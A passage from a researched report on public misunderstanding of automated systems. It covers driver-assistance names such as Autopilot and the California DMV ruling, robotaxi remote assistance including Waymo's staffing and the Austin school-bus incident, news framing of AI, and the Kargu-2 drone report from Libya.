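| Texting | 16% | 32% |
| Watching a film or video | 8% | 16% |
| Sleeping | 6% | 7% |

Owners were no more cautious than the public, and they were twice as likely to think texting was safe. The two surveys worded their questions differently, and people who already trusted Autopilot were presumably more likely to buy it, so the table doesn't show that owning a Tesla makes people overconfident. But it suggests that people who have used the system make the error too.

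The figures for sleeping should be given less weight than they usually are. In the 2021 survey, 3% of Autopilot users also said it was safe to sleep while driving with the system *off*. Those respondents must have been careless or joking, and similar answers could account for all of the 3% in Teoh's survey who approved of napping with the other systems.

The owners' answers also show that the name is not the only influence, and perhaps not the main one. Mueller and colleagues asked whether people were comfortable letting the car drive itself without watching the road. Among Super Cruise users, 53% said yes, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users. If beliefs depended only on the name, Autopilot users should have been the most comfortable. Super Cruise's hands-free design may have given its users more confidence, but the groups differed in other ways too. Super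 Cruise users were older, and 90% of them answered by phone, while two-thirds of the Autopilot users answered online.

Most Super Cruise users knew that they could let go of the wheel. Seventy-four percent thought it was safe to do so for a few seconds and 52% for longer, compared with 27% of the public who thought so after hearing only the name. But about half of the users were also comfortable not watching the road, which Cadillac does not allow. The two surveys were of different people, so nobody observed an owner going from underestimating the system to overestimating it. Still, a driver who discovers that the car can steer itself could easily conclude that it can also watch the road.

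### Over- and under-attribution among owners

In *Design intent gets lost in translation*, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) later asked owners more directly what each system was designed to allow. They surveyed 1,260 owners of Tesla, General Motors (GM), Ford and Nissan or Infiniti cars between August 2023 and March 2024. To take part, owners had to find information about their system on a picture of the dashboard. Nearly 1,500 people failed, so the final sample probably understood the technology better than most owners do.

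Tesla's Autopilot and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist required hands on the wheel, but 45% of Tesla owners and 38% of Nissan owners thought the system let them drive hands-free for 30 seconds or more. GM's Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise did allow extended hands-free driving on certain roads, but 59% of GM owners and 46% of Ford owners thought theirs did not. This surprised the researchers because both companies advertise the hands-free feature heavily.

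These are the clearest figures on under-attribution in this field, because the question was about the system's design and had a known answer. Some owners may still have answered from their own driving experience. A Tesla owner who has often driven for half a minute without a warning may be describing what the car lets them do rather than what Tesla permits. A GM owner who rarely drives on roads where the system works may be describing their usual trip rather than the system's design.

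Owners also misjudged when the car was helping them steer. When a driver steered within the lane, for example to leave more room beside a lorry, the Ford and Nissan systems kept helping, while the Tesla and GM systems stopped steering. Most owners of each make believed that theirs kept helping. A Tesla driver who believed this could move over, relax their grip and expect the car to hold its lane after it had stopped steering.

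Road studies show that some people use these systems in ways the manufacturers forbid. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli cite several in which drivers appeared to treat hands-on systems as hands-free, and others in which drivers did more distracting things as they got used to the automation. This behaviour is weak evidence of what drivers believe, because many people text at the wheel against their own judgment. In the 2021 survey, 18% of Autopilot users said they at least sometimes texted with the system off, though only 3% thought that was safe. With it on, 44% said they did and 32% thought it was safe. A researcher who films a driver looking at a phone therefore can't tell whether the driver has misunderstood the car.

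Recent interviews give some support to Tesla's view that experience teaches people the system's limits. For *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 US drivers, 12 of them in Teslas, who had owned their cars for at least six months. One had noticed that the car tried to stop at the crest of a hill because it couldn't see the road beyond. Another said the car would avoid only things that looked like traffic cones, and a third didn't use the system among crowds of tourists. Their ideas about when to take over were useful and sounded accurate. But they were volunteers, many of whom had probably thought about the technology more than most drivers, and they had learned its limits by seeing it fail.

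Recent surveys of the wider public are less informative about names. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026), a US research charity, showed respondents a video explaining the automation levels before asking for their opinions. This made the opinions better informed, but it removed the misunderstandings that a study of names would need to measure. *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation*, the Colorado Department of Transportation's summary of the findings, reports that drivers' preferences have shifted towards Level 2, while their comfort with fully automated private cars and robotaxis has declined.

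### One car under two names

In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) used invented names to avoid the influence of a real system's reputation. They recruited 90 people around Washington, DC, who had never driven a car with a Level 2 system, and had them all drive the same Cadillac with Super Cruise, with its logos covered. Half learned to use a system called "DriveAssist" and the other half one called "AutonoDrive".

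The training for both names contained the same essential safety information and nothing false, but it differed in emphasis. The DriveAssist materials stressed the system's limits and the driver's responsibility, and showed a driver with hands resting near the wheel. The AutonoDrive materials stressed what the system could do, and showed a smiling driver with her hands behind her head. Within each half, participants learned from a printed guide, a video or a demonstration on the road. They then answered questions before and after driving about 31 miles on a motorway with a researcher beside them.

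After the training, 88 of the 90 participants correctly said that they could take their hands off the wheel but had to pay attention to the road at all times. The emphasis made no difference to that, but it did affect what people thought the car could do. The questionnaire described eight possible collisions, such as a deer walking towards the lane, and asked whether the system would avoid them without the driver's help. The AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident that it would in all eight cases, although in most of them the system was unlikely to do enough to prevent a collision.

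| Measure | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Knew, after the drive, that the system does not respond to vehicles at the sides | 84% | 44% |
| Knew, after the drive, that it does not respond to vehicles behind | 89% | 69% |
| Share of sampled driving time with both hands away from the wheel | 77% | 88% |
| Share of sampled driving time with feet away from the pedals | 54% | 70% |
| Said the name makes the system sound more capable than it is | 11% | 42% |

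Nearly everyone understood the system's granted autonomy, but the AutonoDrive group overestimated its capability. People could know that they had to supervise the system without knowing which situations would require them to step in. A driver who expects the car to deal with a vehicle drifting in from the side may react too late, even while watching attentively.

After the drive, the groups differed significantly on only three of the eight collisions. The AutonoDrive group's answers had not changed significantly, while the DriveAssist group had become more confident on five of the eight. The proportion of the DriveAssist group who thought the system would slow down for a tight curve taken too fast rose from 27% to 62%. The motorway was quiet, and participants saw the car do well for half an hour without encountering the situations in the questions.

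In an earlier simulator experiment by Beggiato and Krems, which Singer and Jenness describe, 51 participants read a description of adaptive cruise control that was accurate, left out possible problems or added problems that did not exist. Over three simulated trips, however, their expectations became more accurate. In a later study on real roads, the same researchers and two colleagues found that drivers tended to forget limitations they had read about but never experienced. These results suggest that driving corrects a mistaken belief only if something on the road exposes the mistake. Tesla's appeal to owners' experience is therefore stronger for common failures than for rare ones, which are often more dangerous.

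Super Cruise permits drivers to take their hands off the wheel, so the AutonoDrive group was using the car correctly, and some of the DriveAssist group may have been more cautious than necessary. This makes the differences in behaviour less worrying than they first appear. A better test came when the system handed back control without advance warning. Twenty-three percent of AutonoDrive participants took more than five seconds to take the wheel, compared with 6% of DriveAssist participants. But at the four-second limit the researchers had chosen beforehand, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Some participants may also have been waiting for the researcher in the next seat to say something.

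The experiment cannot show what the name did by itself, because the name changed together with the pictures, the wording and even the demonstrator's enthusiasm. Dorsch and Deroy, in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, give a reason not to assume that a word is enough. They gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, and the choice of term made no significant difference to how people judged specific driving situations. (Both words are favourable, and neither implies that a car drives itself, so this was a milder contrast than Autopilot and Traffic Jam Assist.)

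People sometimes seem to overestimate a system's autonomy even without a product name. The advertisement for volunteers in the AAA experiment said only that the technology could manage a car's speed and keep it in its lane while the driver left the controls alone. The researchers, who did not keep a count, noticed that many volunteers arrived expecting something like a Level 3 car. This fits the idea from the first section that people infer a system's independence from the part of its work they can see.

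### Autonowashing

The researcher Liza Dixon coined the term "autonowashing", modelled on "greenwashing", in *Autonowashing* (2020), and Robertson uses it for exaggerated claims of this kind. Dixon's definition, as quoted by Guidehouse Insights, covers unverified or misleading claims that "misrepresent the appropriate level of human supervision" a partly autonomous product needs. A claim can meet this definition even if nobody believes it and the company does not intend to deceive. Read literally, the definition also covers claims that overstate how much supervision a product needs, although Dixon is concerned with overstated capabilities.

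Dixon proposes that marketing and media descriptions affect what people think a system can do, and therefore how they use it. Oxford Law Blogs (2021) describes the harmful case, in which people trust the car too much and then misuse it or override its safety features.

Good experimental evidence supports the first link, from description to belief. Teoh randomly assigned names, Singer and Jenness randomly assigned whole training packages, and in both studies people's answers depended on which one they were given. The participants had no experience with the system, so the studies show how a first impression forms but not how long it lasts among owners.

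There is less evidence for the second link, from belief to misuse. The AutonoDrive group only said they were more willing to eat or make phone calls at the wheel. A German simulator experiment by Körber, Baseler and Bengler, which Singer and Jenness also describe, observed behaviour. Participants who had read material designed to increase their trust looked away from the road for longer, reacted more slowly when they had to take over, and were more likely to crash. However, the experiment simulated a Level 3 car, in which drivers may look away until the car alerts them. None of these studies followed real buyers from seeing an advertisement to forming a belief and then having an accident.

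The US National Transportation Safety Board named overreliance on Autopilot as a factor in a fatal crash, and one of its members, Christopher Hart, worried that drivers might conclude from the name that they needn't pay attention. Investigators can establish that a driver's hands were off the wheel, but usually not whether the driver had misunderstood the name, had learned from months of uneventful driving to expect no trouble, or knew the risk and took it.

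### The California case against Tesla

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car manufacturers and dealers in the state, objected on consumer-law grounds to Tesla's use of the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It also objected to a statement in Tesla's marketing from May 2021 that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". News reports date the DMV's first accusations to 2022, although the DMV's own summary gives November 2023.

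An administrative judge refused Tesla's request to dismiss the case in June 2024, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). That ruling did not address whether the claims were true. A five-day hearing followed in July 2025, and in November the judge proposed a decision against Tesla. In a passage quoted by the Daily Dot, the judge wrote that a reasonable consumer would probably think a car with "Full Self-Driving Capability" could travel safely without a driver's constant attention, and that this belief is wrong.

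The DMV adopted those findings on 16 December 2025, ruling that both names were misleading and broke state law (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would take effect. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

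On 17 February 2026, the California DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Within a week, news emerged that Tesla was suing to overturn the false advertising ruling against it, which Korosec described as reopening a dispute that had seemed settled (*Tesla's battle with the California Department of Motor Vehicles isn't over*, 2026). Tesla argues that the DMV produced no evidence that California consumers were actually confused. It also says that nobody can buy or use the features without seeing repeated warnings that they require supervision (heise online, *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*). No court appears to have ruled on the suit by early December 2026.

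In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided that buyers could not sue as a class over a separate claim that Tesla misled them about self-driving. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that the court found no proof that all of them had seen the same allegedly false statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the buyers have asked the full court to reconsider.

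### What the finding proves about drivers' beliefs

The California decision establishes what Tesla published and that its cars could not do what the words implied. It doesn't establish how many buyers misunderstood the name, because the judge asked what a *reasonable* consumer would *likely* think, which is a judgment about language and ordinary expectations. The decision would be equally consistent with 10% or 80% of Tesla buyers misunderstanding the name. It also doesn't establish how long their misunderstanding lasted or how they drove.

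Tesla's complaint about missing evidence of confusion is therefore reasonable as social science, whatever its legal merit. The research provides only some of that evidence. Teoh found confusion about "Autopilot" among US drivers, but those drivers had seen none of Tesla's warnings. The evidence is much weaker for the more extravagant name, "Full Self-Driving Capability". It was not among the five names in Teoh's survey, and the 2023–24 survey of owners deliberately left Full Self-Driving out.

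The AAA experiment is the most relevant evidence on the warnings, and it gives some support to both Tesla and the DMV. Supporting Tesla's position, 88 of 90 people learned from clear instructions that they had to keep watching the road, even when the system's name exaggerated its abilities. But people who had received all the correct safety information were still more likely to overestimate the car when the presentation was enthusiastic, which supports the DMV. Participants had also just finished a training session, which few people do before buying a car. Among Autopilot users who had driven with Tesla's actual warnings, 42% were comfortable not watching the road.

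## Robotaxis and the people who help them remotely

A robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat, and staff help it from offices that may be on another continent. Passengers and passers-by can't see what the staff do, so their beliefs depend on what companies, politicians and journalists tell them.

### What happens when a robotaxi needs help

In early 2026 seven American companies described their remote assistance to Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating it. Most of them follow similar steps. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compared the staff who support Aurora's driverless lorries to dispatchers who advise human drivers. The robotaxi company Motional gave a fuller example in its letter to Markey. A car stops at a pickup area with unusual traffic controls and sends a remote agent a proposed plan for getting through. The agent approves the plan or suggests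 another, such as two lane changes to get around a blockage. The car's software then checks the surroundings again and carries out the manoeuvre only if it detects no danger.

Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company, described a broader use of remote help in its letter of 17 February. Its cars send requests in ambiguous situations even when the software could confidently continue without an answer. Each request goes to an available agent trained for that type of question. Some agents only check whether a car is clean or occupied, while others suggest paths around obstacles. Agents answer in seconds on average, but the software usually resolves the question before they reply. It can also reject or delay a suggestion. In one of Waymo's examples, the car held off following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it.

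In teleoperation, by contrast, a remote worker drives the car. Tesla told Markey that its staff may do this as a last resort, for example to move a car out of an awkward position without waiting for someone to arrive. They can take over only when the car is at or near a standstill, and cannot drive it faster than 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a more limited tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour. The company said it had never used this tool outside training. Baidu's robotaxis in China launched with remote operators who could take control if necessary, according to The Irish Times' *Why driverless vehicles just can't quit humans* (2025).

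Connection delays matter much more for teleoperation than for remote advice. Waymo put the median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 from its foreign ones. A slow connection could cause a remote driver to brake too late and hit a pedestrian, but a robotaxi waiting for advice still does its own emergency braking. Late advice can still be wrong if the scene has changed, so the software needs to check it before acting.

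### How assistants became "remote drivers"

Remote assistance had been publicly described before 2026. Waymo published an explanation with videos in 2024. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) also explained that Waymo's cars contact remote staff, who give advice but do not take control.

On 3 February 2026 Markey wrote to the seven companies, warning that hostile actors who seized an overseas centre might gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles", as MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026) reported. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, revealed that some of its assistants worked in the Philippines. Waymo told the senators that the assistants "provide guidance" and "do not remotely drive the vehicles".

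The testimony went viral, and some people who shared it dropped that distinction. One post was headlined *Remote drivers intervene in unusual situations*, although its text described agents who gave guidance when a car requested it. The post's stated aim was to correct the "myth" that such systems are fully autonomous. A reader who had believed that robotaxis never needed people would have learned something true from it, but could also have come away thinking that somebody in Manila was steering, and so gone from overestimating the cars' autonomy to underestimating it. The headline shows how readers could make this mistake, but not how many did.

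Waymo replied on 17 February with its letter and a public statement. It told Markey that it had "not used remote driving" and that about half of its assistants were in the United States. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that Representative Buddy Carter asked the Transportation Department on the same day to investigate the staff in the Philippines. Carter was concerned about road safety and national security, and those concerns apply whether or not anyone overseas can drive the cars remotely.

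Markey published his findings on 31 March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). His staff acknowledged that assistants generally do not steer, brake or accelerate, but argued that frequent help would still undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. All seven companies had refused to disclose how often assistants helped. Tesla's refusal especially worried Markey's office, because Tesla permits some remote driving and has sold a supervised system as "Full Self-Driving".

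Most of the companies treated the figures, or operational details generally, as confidential. Waymo called them trade secrets, though it said its cars were making fewer requests per mile than before. May Mobility added that companies measure assistance differently, so comparisons could mislead. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. That suggests its cars got better at passing obstacles, but it doesn't show whether they needed less help overall, because the total number of remote interactions may have risen.

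### What 70 assistants for 3,000 cars can show

The best public evidence of how much remote help robotaxis get is indirect. *Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026) states that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is roughly one assistant for every 43 cars.

If all 3,000 cars are running and each of the 70 assistants helps one car at a time, at most 70 cars can be receiving help at any moment. Help can therefore cover at most about 2.3% of the cars' running time (70 ÷ 3,000). The limit is higher if some cars are parked or charging, because the same 70 people then have fewer running cars to help.

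| Cars running | Cars per assistant | Most running time that help could cover |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 43 | 2.3% |
| 2,000 | 29 | 3.5% |
| 1,500 | 21 | 4.7% |
| 1,000 | 14 | 7.0% |

If people drove Waymo's cars remotely all the time, each moving car would need at least one person. We can rule this out from Waymo's staffing and mileage figures, without assuming how many cars are running. Waymo has 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, who together work 11,760 hours a week, and its cars drive over four million miles a week. If the assistants drove all those miles, they would have to average about 340 miles per hour.

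Waymo provides over 400,000 rides a week, so by the same calculation its assistants can spend an average of at most about 1.8 minutes on each. The true average must be lower, because some of the 70 assistants deal with collisions and tow trucks, and others will be waiting for a request.

The ratio limits the time people spend helping, not the number of requests. It therefore doesn't prove that Waymo's system handles the "vast majority" of driving situations without requesting human input, as the website Human Progress concluded it did. Seventy fully occupied assistants could give more than ten answers per ride if each took ten seconds, but fewer than one if each took two minutes. The actual number of answers could be far below either figure, and many requests receive no human answer.

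The time a remote assistant spends helping a car also doesn't show how important the help was. An assistant might spend five minutes on a car that is safely parked and two seconds telling another car that a traffic light is green.

The robotaxi company Cruise had a similar controversy in November 2023, when it was already in trouble because one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian in a crash. The New York Times reported that Cruise's staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied that its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. As with the delivery robots in the first section, both figures could be right, because one measures the distance between interventions and the other measures the share of time a car is being helped. A car averaging 12 miles per hour takes 20 minutes to cover four miles. If it gets help once in that time, for 36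 seconds, it receives assistance 3% of the time.

In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman says the disclosure should not have caused a scandal, since other companies also rely on remote staff. Waymo's ratio can't establish that its cars need less help than Cruise's did, because a limit of 2.3% or more overlaps with the 2% to 4% that Vogt gave for Cruise.

### When too many cars needed an answer

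The ratio also doesn't show what happens when many cars send requests at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo (2026) described the evening to California's Public Utilities Commission. Its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before crossing. At about 5 pm the requests rose far above their usual number, and the assistants fell behind. Some cars stood at junctions waiting for an answer and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service just before 6 pm.

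In the affected area, 829 Waymo cars operated at some point between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops that met the commission's definition of a "stoppage event", in which a car is stopped for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. Local News Matters reported that over 1,500 of the vehicles had become "inoperable", apparently confusing stops with cars. Waymo said that over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on autonomously, which means that at most 63 ended with someone retrieving the car.

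A car described as "driving autonomously" when it left the junction may still have received advice from a person. A stop doesn't necessarily show that a car depended on a human, because Waymo says the total includes ordinary traffic delays. But according to the filing, when a car requests confirmation at a dark signal, it is designed to wait for the answer. The phrase "only advice" obscures the fact that a car may control all its own movements and still not move until a person responds.

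In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith thinks this could affect a car's official level of automation. Smith argues that a system is properly Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a safe state while it waits for help. If it pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, Level 3 might be more accurate. However, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to a company statement that Smith quotes, so the failure was far from universal.

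### Are the assistants drivers?

Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, gives the strongest case for calling the assistants drivers. He argues that they perform parts of the driving task. Despite the title of his essay, he does not believe that people in the Philippines are steering cars through American cities. In a San Francisco case he cites, an assistant told a Waymo car that a red light was green. The car entered the junction and had a mishap with a vehicle that had the right of way, though nobody was seriously injured. Koopman argues that we would normally call whoever decides to enter a junction on red the driver and hold that person responsible.

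Waymo responds that the car's software performs the whole driving task in real time and treats human input as information it may reject. This argument has some merit, since a passenger who wrongly tells a human driver that the road is clear can help cause a crash without becoming the driver. But a passenger's remark is incidental, whereas answering such questions is a remote assistant's job, and Waymo builds its cars to use the answers.

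On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes what followed. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

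Waymo's description of the division of work is partly accurate. The car stopped without help, sent the question itself and did all the steering and braking. The assistant was not watching the road for danger and had no part in the trip until the question arrived. Someone who pictures a remote driver would badly underestimate how much the car did alone.

But the assistant's one-word answer appears to have settled whether the car should go, and deciding that is as much a part of driving as turning the wheel. Of the four stages of a task, a person did the analysis, and the car's decision depended on it. Someone who hears "advice" and assumes it makes little difference would overestimate the car's independence at that stage.

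The case also shows a gap in the assurance that cars reject dangerous advice. Waymo wrote in its letter that the software refuses *path suggestions* that are unsafe in current conditions. A car can check a path for obstacles, but an answer to a factual question is harder to check, because the car sent the question when its own interpretation was in doubt. The lane beside the bus was clear, but a child might have stepped out. The car had stopped because of a traffic rule, which the answer led it to treat as not applying.

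It is unclear how much the wrong answer mattered. The safety board has not determined a probable cause, and the car might eventually have driven on even without a reply. Waymo's cars had illegally passed school buses in Texas at least 19 times that school year before a December recall, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). In that recall, Waymo updated the software of 3,067 cars, which suggests that the software itself caused at least some of the earlier mistakes.

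Markey's office cited the incident when it asked whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had contributed. Neither is an obvious explanation, because the assistant was in Michigan and Markey's objection about licences concerned Waymo's overseas staff. The video could still have been late or unclear, but moving every assistant to the United States would not have prevented this error.

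Koopman's *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?* divides the human work among six roles: operator, supervisor, decider, responder, standby and maintainer. This scheme fits the facts better than his earlier suggestion that a Waymo car might be said to drop to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds when it requests help, because no assistant supervises the car continuously. The assistant in Michigan was a decider. The NTSB reported that after a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, another assistant in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. That assistant acted mostly as a responder. Both assistants did work that affected safety, though neither was an operator.

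### Rules since April 2026

California's new rules, adopted on 28 April, treat remote driving and remote assistance as separate jobs and set licence, permit and training requirements for them (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, California DMV, 2026). The state first proposed its own definitions but aligned them with SAE's after the industry complained (*Final Statement of Reasons*, California DMV). Koopman's objection therefore still applies, because a person who wrongly reports the colour of a traffic light is legally an assistant.

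Other rules deal mostly with robotaxis that cause obstructions. Texas tightened its licensing and emergency-planning requirements after robotaxis blocked emergency crews (*Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, EMS1, 2026). California will fine companies whose cars block such crews for more than 30 minutes (Moon, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, 2026). Holland & Knight (2026) reported in July that the federal government had begun its first update of guidance on automated vehicles since 2017, whose topics include remote assistance.

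None of the seven companies appears to have published its rate of remote help by early December 2026, and California's new reports are unlikely to reveal it. The state used to require companies to report "disengagements", each time a test car left autonomous mode, but dropped the rule because many were routine precautions that showed little about safety. Companies must now report "vehicle immobilizations" instead, along with system failures and hard braking. The state's explanation connects immobilization with manual intervention, such as a person getting in and driving the car away, so the Waymo car in Austin would probably not count, because it drove on by itself as soon as it received the wrong answer.

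## News wording and reports of autonomous drone attacks

Most people know about Waymo's remote assistants only from the news, and very few civilians see how soldiers operate military drones. Critics often say journalists exaggerate AI's independence by writing that it "thinks" or "decides". Researchers have counted such wording in news articles and tested whether it influences readers.

### How often journalists describe AI as having a mind

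Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026), in *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, collected 18,032 English-language articles about AI that 15 outlets published between 2022 and 2024. About 9% (1,631) were mainly about large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The researchers used software to find 2,188 sentences with a language model as the grammatical subject, then judged by hand whether each sentence presented the model as an agent, meaning something that acts. Of the articles about language models, 45.5% presented a model as an agent. Only 144 articles (8.8%) credited a model with mental abilities such as thinking, and none gave it feelings.

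Those 144 articles put the share of all 18,032 that used mental descriptions at a minimum of 0.8%. The true share could be higher because the researchers looked for such descriptions only in articles about language models, and the other 16,401 may include stories that describe robots, cars or weapons as having minds. Some journalists used mental language when repeating companies' claims, while others used it to attack those claims, for example by calling chatbots "bullshitters".

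Mackiewicz and colleagues at Iowa State University searched News on the Web, a database of more than 20 billion words of news from 20 countries, for terms for AI paired with "mental verbs" such as "learns", "understands" and "needs". Mackiewicz told News From The States that these pairings were less frequent than earlier research and opinion pieces had suggested. Even this count can overstate how often journalists attribute a mind to AI, because some pairings, such as "AI needs electricity", don't imply one.

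Shardlow, Williams and colleagues (2025) reported a much higher figure in *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, with 88% of news articles containing some human-like wording. They studied 49 articles from BBC News, The New York Times and The Register, collected in May and June 2023, and about 600 abstracts of research papers. Annotators labelled each claim as explicitly human-like ("the model understands"), ambiguous ("the model learned") or neither.

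| Measure | News articles | Research abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with explicitly human-like wording | 7.3% | 2.9% |
| Claims with ambiguous wording | 17.2% | 19.8% |
| Texts with at least one explicit claim | 46.9% | 12.6% |
| Texts with at least one claim of either kind | 87.8% | 64.0% |

An article counts towards the 88% if just one of its claims has human-like wording. The news articles contained about 15 claims each and the abstracts about six, so an article had more chances to qualify. Overall, 24.5% of journalists' claims and 22.7% of scientists' claims had human-like wording. Journalists used explicit wording two and a half times as often, but that category includes the verb "writes", which fairly describes what a chatbot does.

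Headlines may make AI systems sound more human than articles do. *AnthroScore* (2024) measures this by whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence about an AI system better than "it". News headlines scored higher than research abstracts, even when the only papers compared were those the news articles cited. Typical verbs in the human-like headlines were "beat", "fool" and "hire".

These counts don't support the claim that journalists habitually describe AI as having a mind, at least when they write about chatbots. Journalists often make AI the subject of an active verb, but so do scientists, and a sentence like "ChatGPT wrote the letter" is usually true.

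### Whether the wording changes readers' opinions

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, asked 954 people, mostly in South Africa and the UK, to choose between imaginary AI products in eight pairs, such as two drones or two legal advisers. In each pair, one randomly chosen product had a description with human-like wording and the other had a plain description. Asked which product they would trust more for their own use, people chose the one with human-like wording 2,544 times and the other 2,441 times. This 51% share is well within the range of chance.

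Drones were a partial exception. In the first of two studies, the human-like descriptions presented drones as agents that monitor or choose things, and people picked the drone described this way only 43% of the time (135 of 314 choices). In the second study, the descriptions used biological metaphors instead, and the choices were almost even. Perhaps the language of agency convinced people that the drone was independent, and they disliked that. But with eight pairs of products, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about 10% of the time.

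The participants' written comments reveal more about perceived autonomy than their choices do. One person preferred a plainly described autonomous vehicle because "there is both a person driving it and an AI in it", although the description hadn't mentioned a driver. Another preferred an assistant "powered by automatic pattern matching" to AI, without realising that it was AI. Removing the human-like words did not give these readers an accurate picture, and may have led them to underestimate the systems' autonomy. Comments were optional, so they can't show how common such misunderstandings were.

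*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 718 Americans read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. One version of the text stated that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other stated that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions before and after reading, including who is responsible for harm from AI and whether humans could lose control of it. When the results for both technologies were combined, the evidence favoured no difference between the versions on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other.

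Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe from AI. They became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, so a single reading session could change some opinions. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the articles changed their views on loss of control, the measure closest to autonomy. The experiment did not establish that any text could shift this measure.

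Neither team asked how much a system does without people. A journalist could mislead readers about this by falsely reporting that a drone attacked without an operator, even without using any mental verbs. To find such errors, we have to compare what journalists wrote with what was known about the event.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors the country's arms embargo for the Security Council, published a 548-page report. Paragraph 63 describes fighting in 2020, when forces allied with the government in Tripoli drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. It attributed the attacks to "unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", and gave the Turkish-made Kargu-2 as an example of the latter. It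 also mentioned "other loitering munitions", small aircraft that wait over an area until there is a target, then dive into the target and explode.

The panel added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. It called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

The "or" leaves open which kind of weapon attacked which troops. The remark about programming describes how people had set up the weapons, but doesn't establish which mode a Kargu-2 was in during any attack. The panel never stated that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. The next paragraph of its report mentions "significant casualties", but these were among the air-defence systems that Haftar's forces had received from the United Arab Emirates.

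The UN Panel of Experts on Libya had to find out who had broken the arms embargo. To do that, it had to establish that Turkish drones had reached Libya, but not how soldiers had used them there. In its list of violations, the panel described the Kargu-2 only as a "loitering munition".

Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* points out that the experts had worked mostly from a distance because of the war and the pandemic, relying on witnesses and social media. Without equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals, it is hard to see how they could have known that no operator was involved. Photographs of wreckage can show a drone's model, and therefore its capabilities, but not whether an operator chose its last target.

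### How a capability became an event

New Scientist and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists drew attention to the paragraph in May 2021, and other outlets followed. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* opens with the claim that a drone that "can select and engage targets on its own attacked soldiers". The sentence may be true, but readers will naturally assume that the drone used this capability in the attack, and the sentence gives no evidence that it did. The article does later add "if confirmed".

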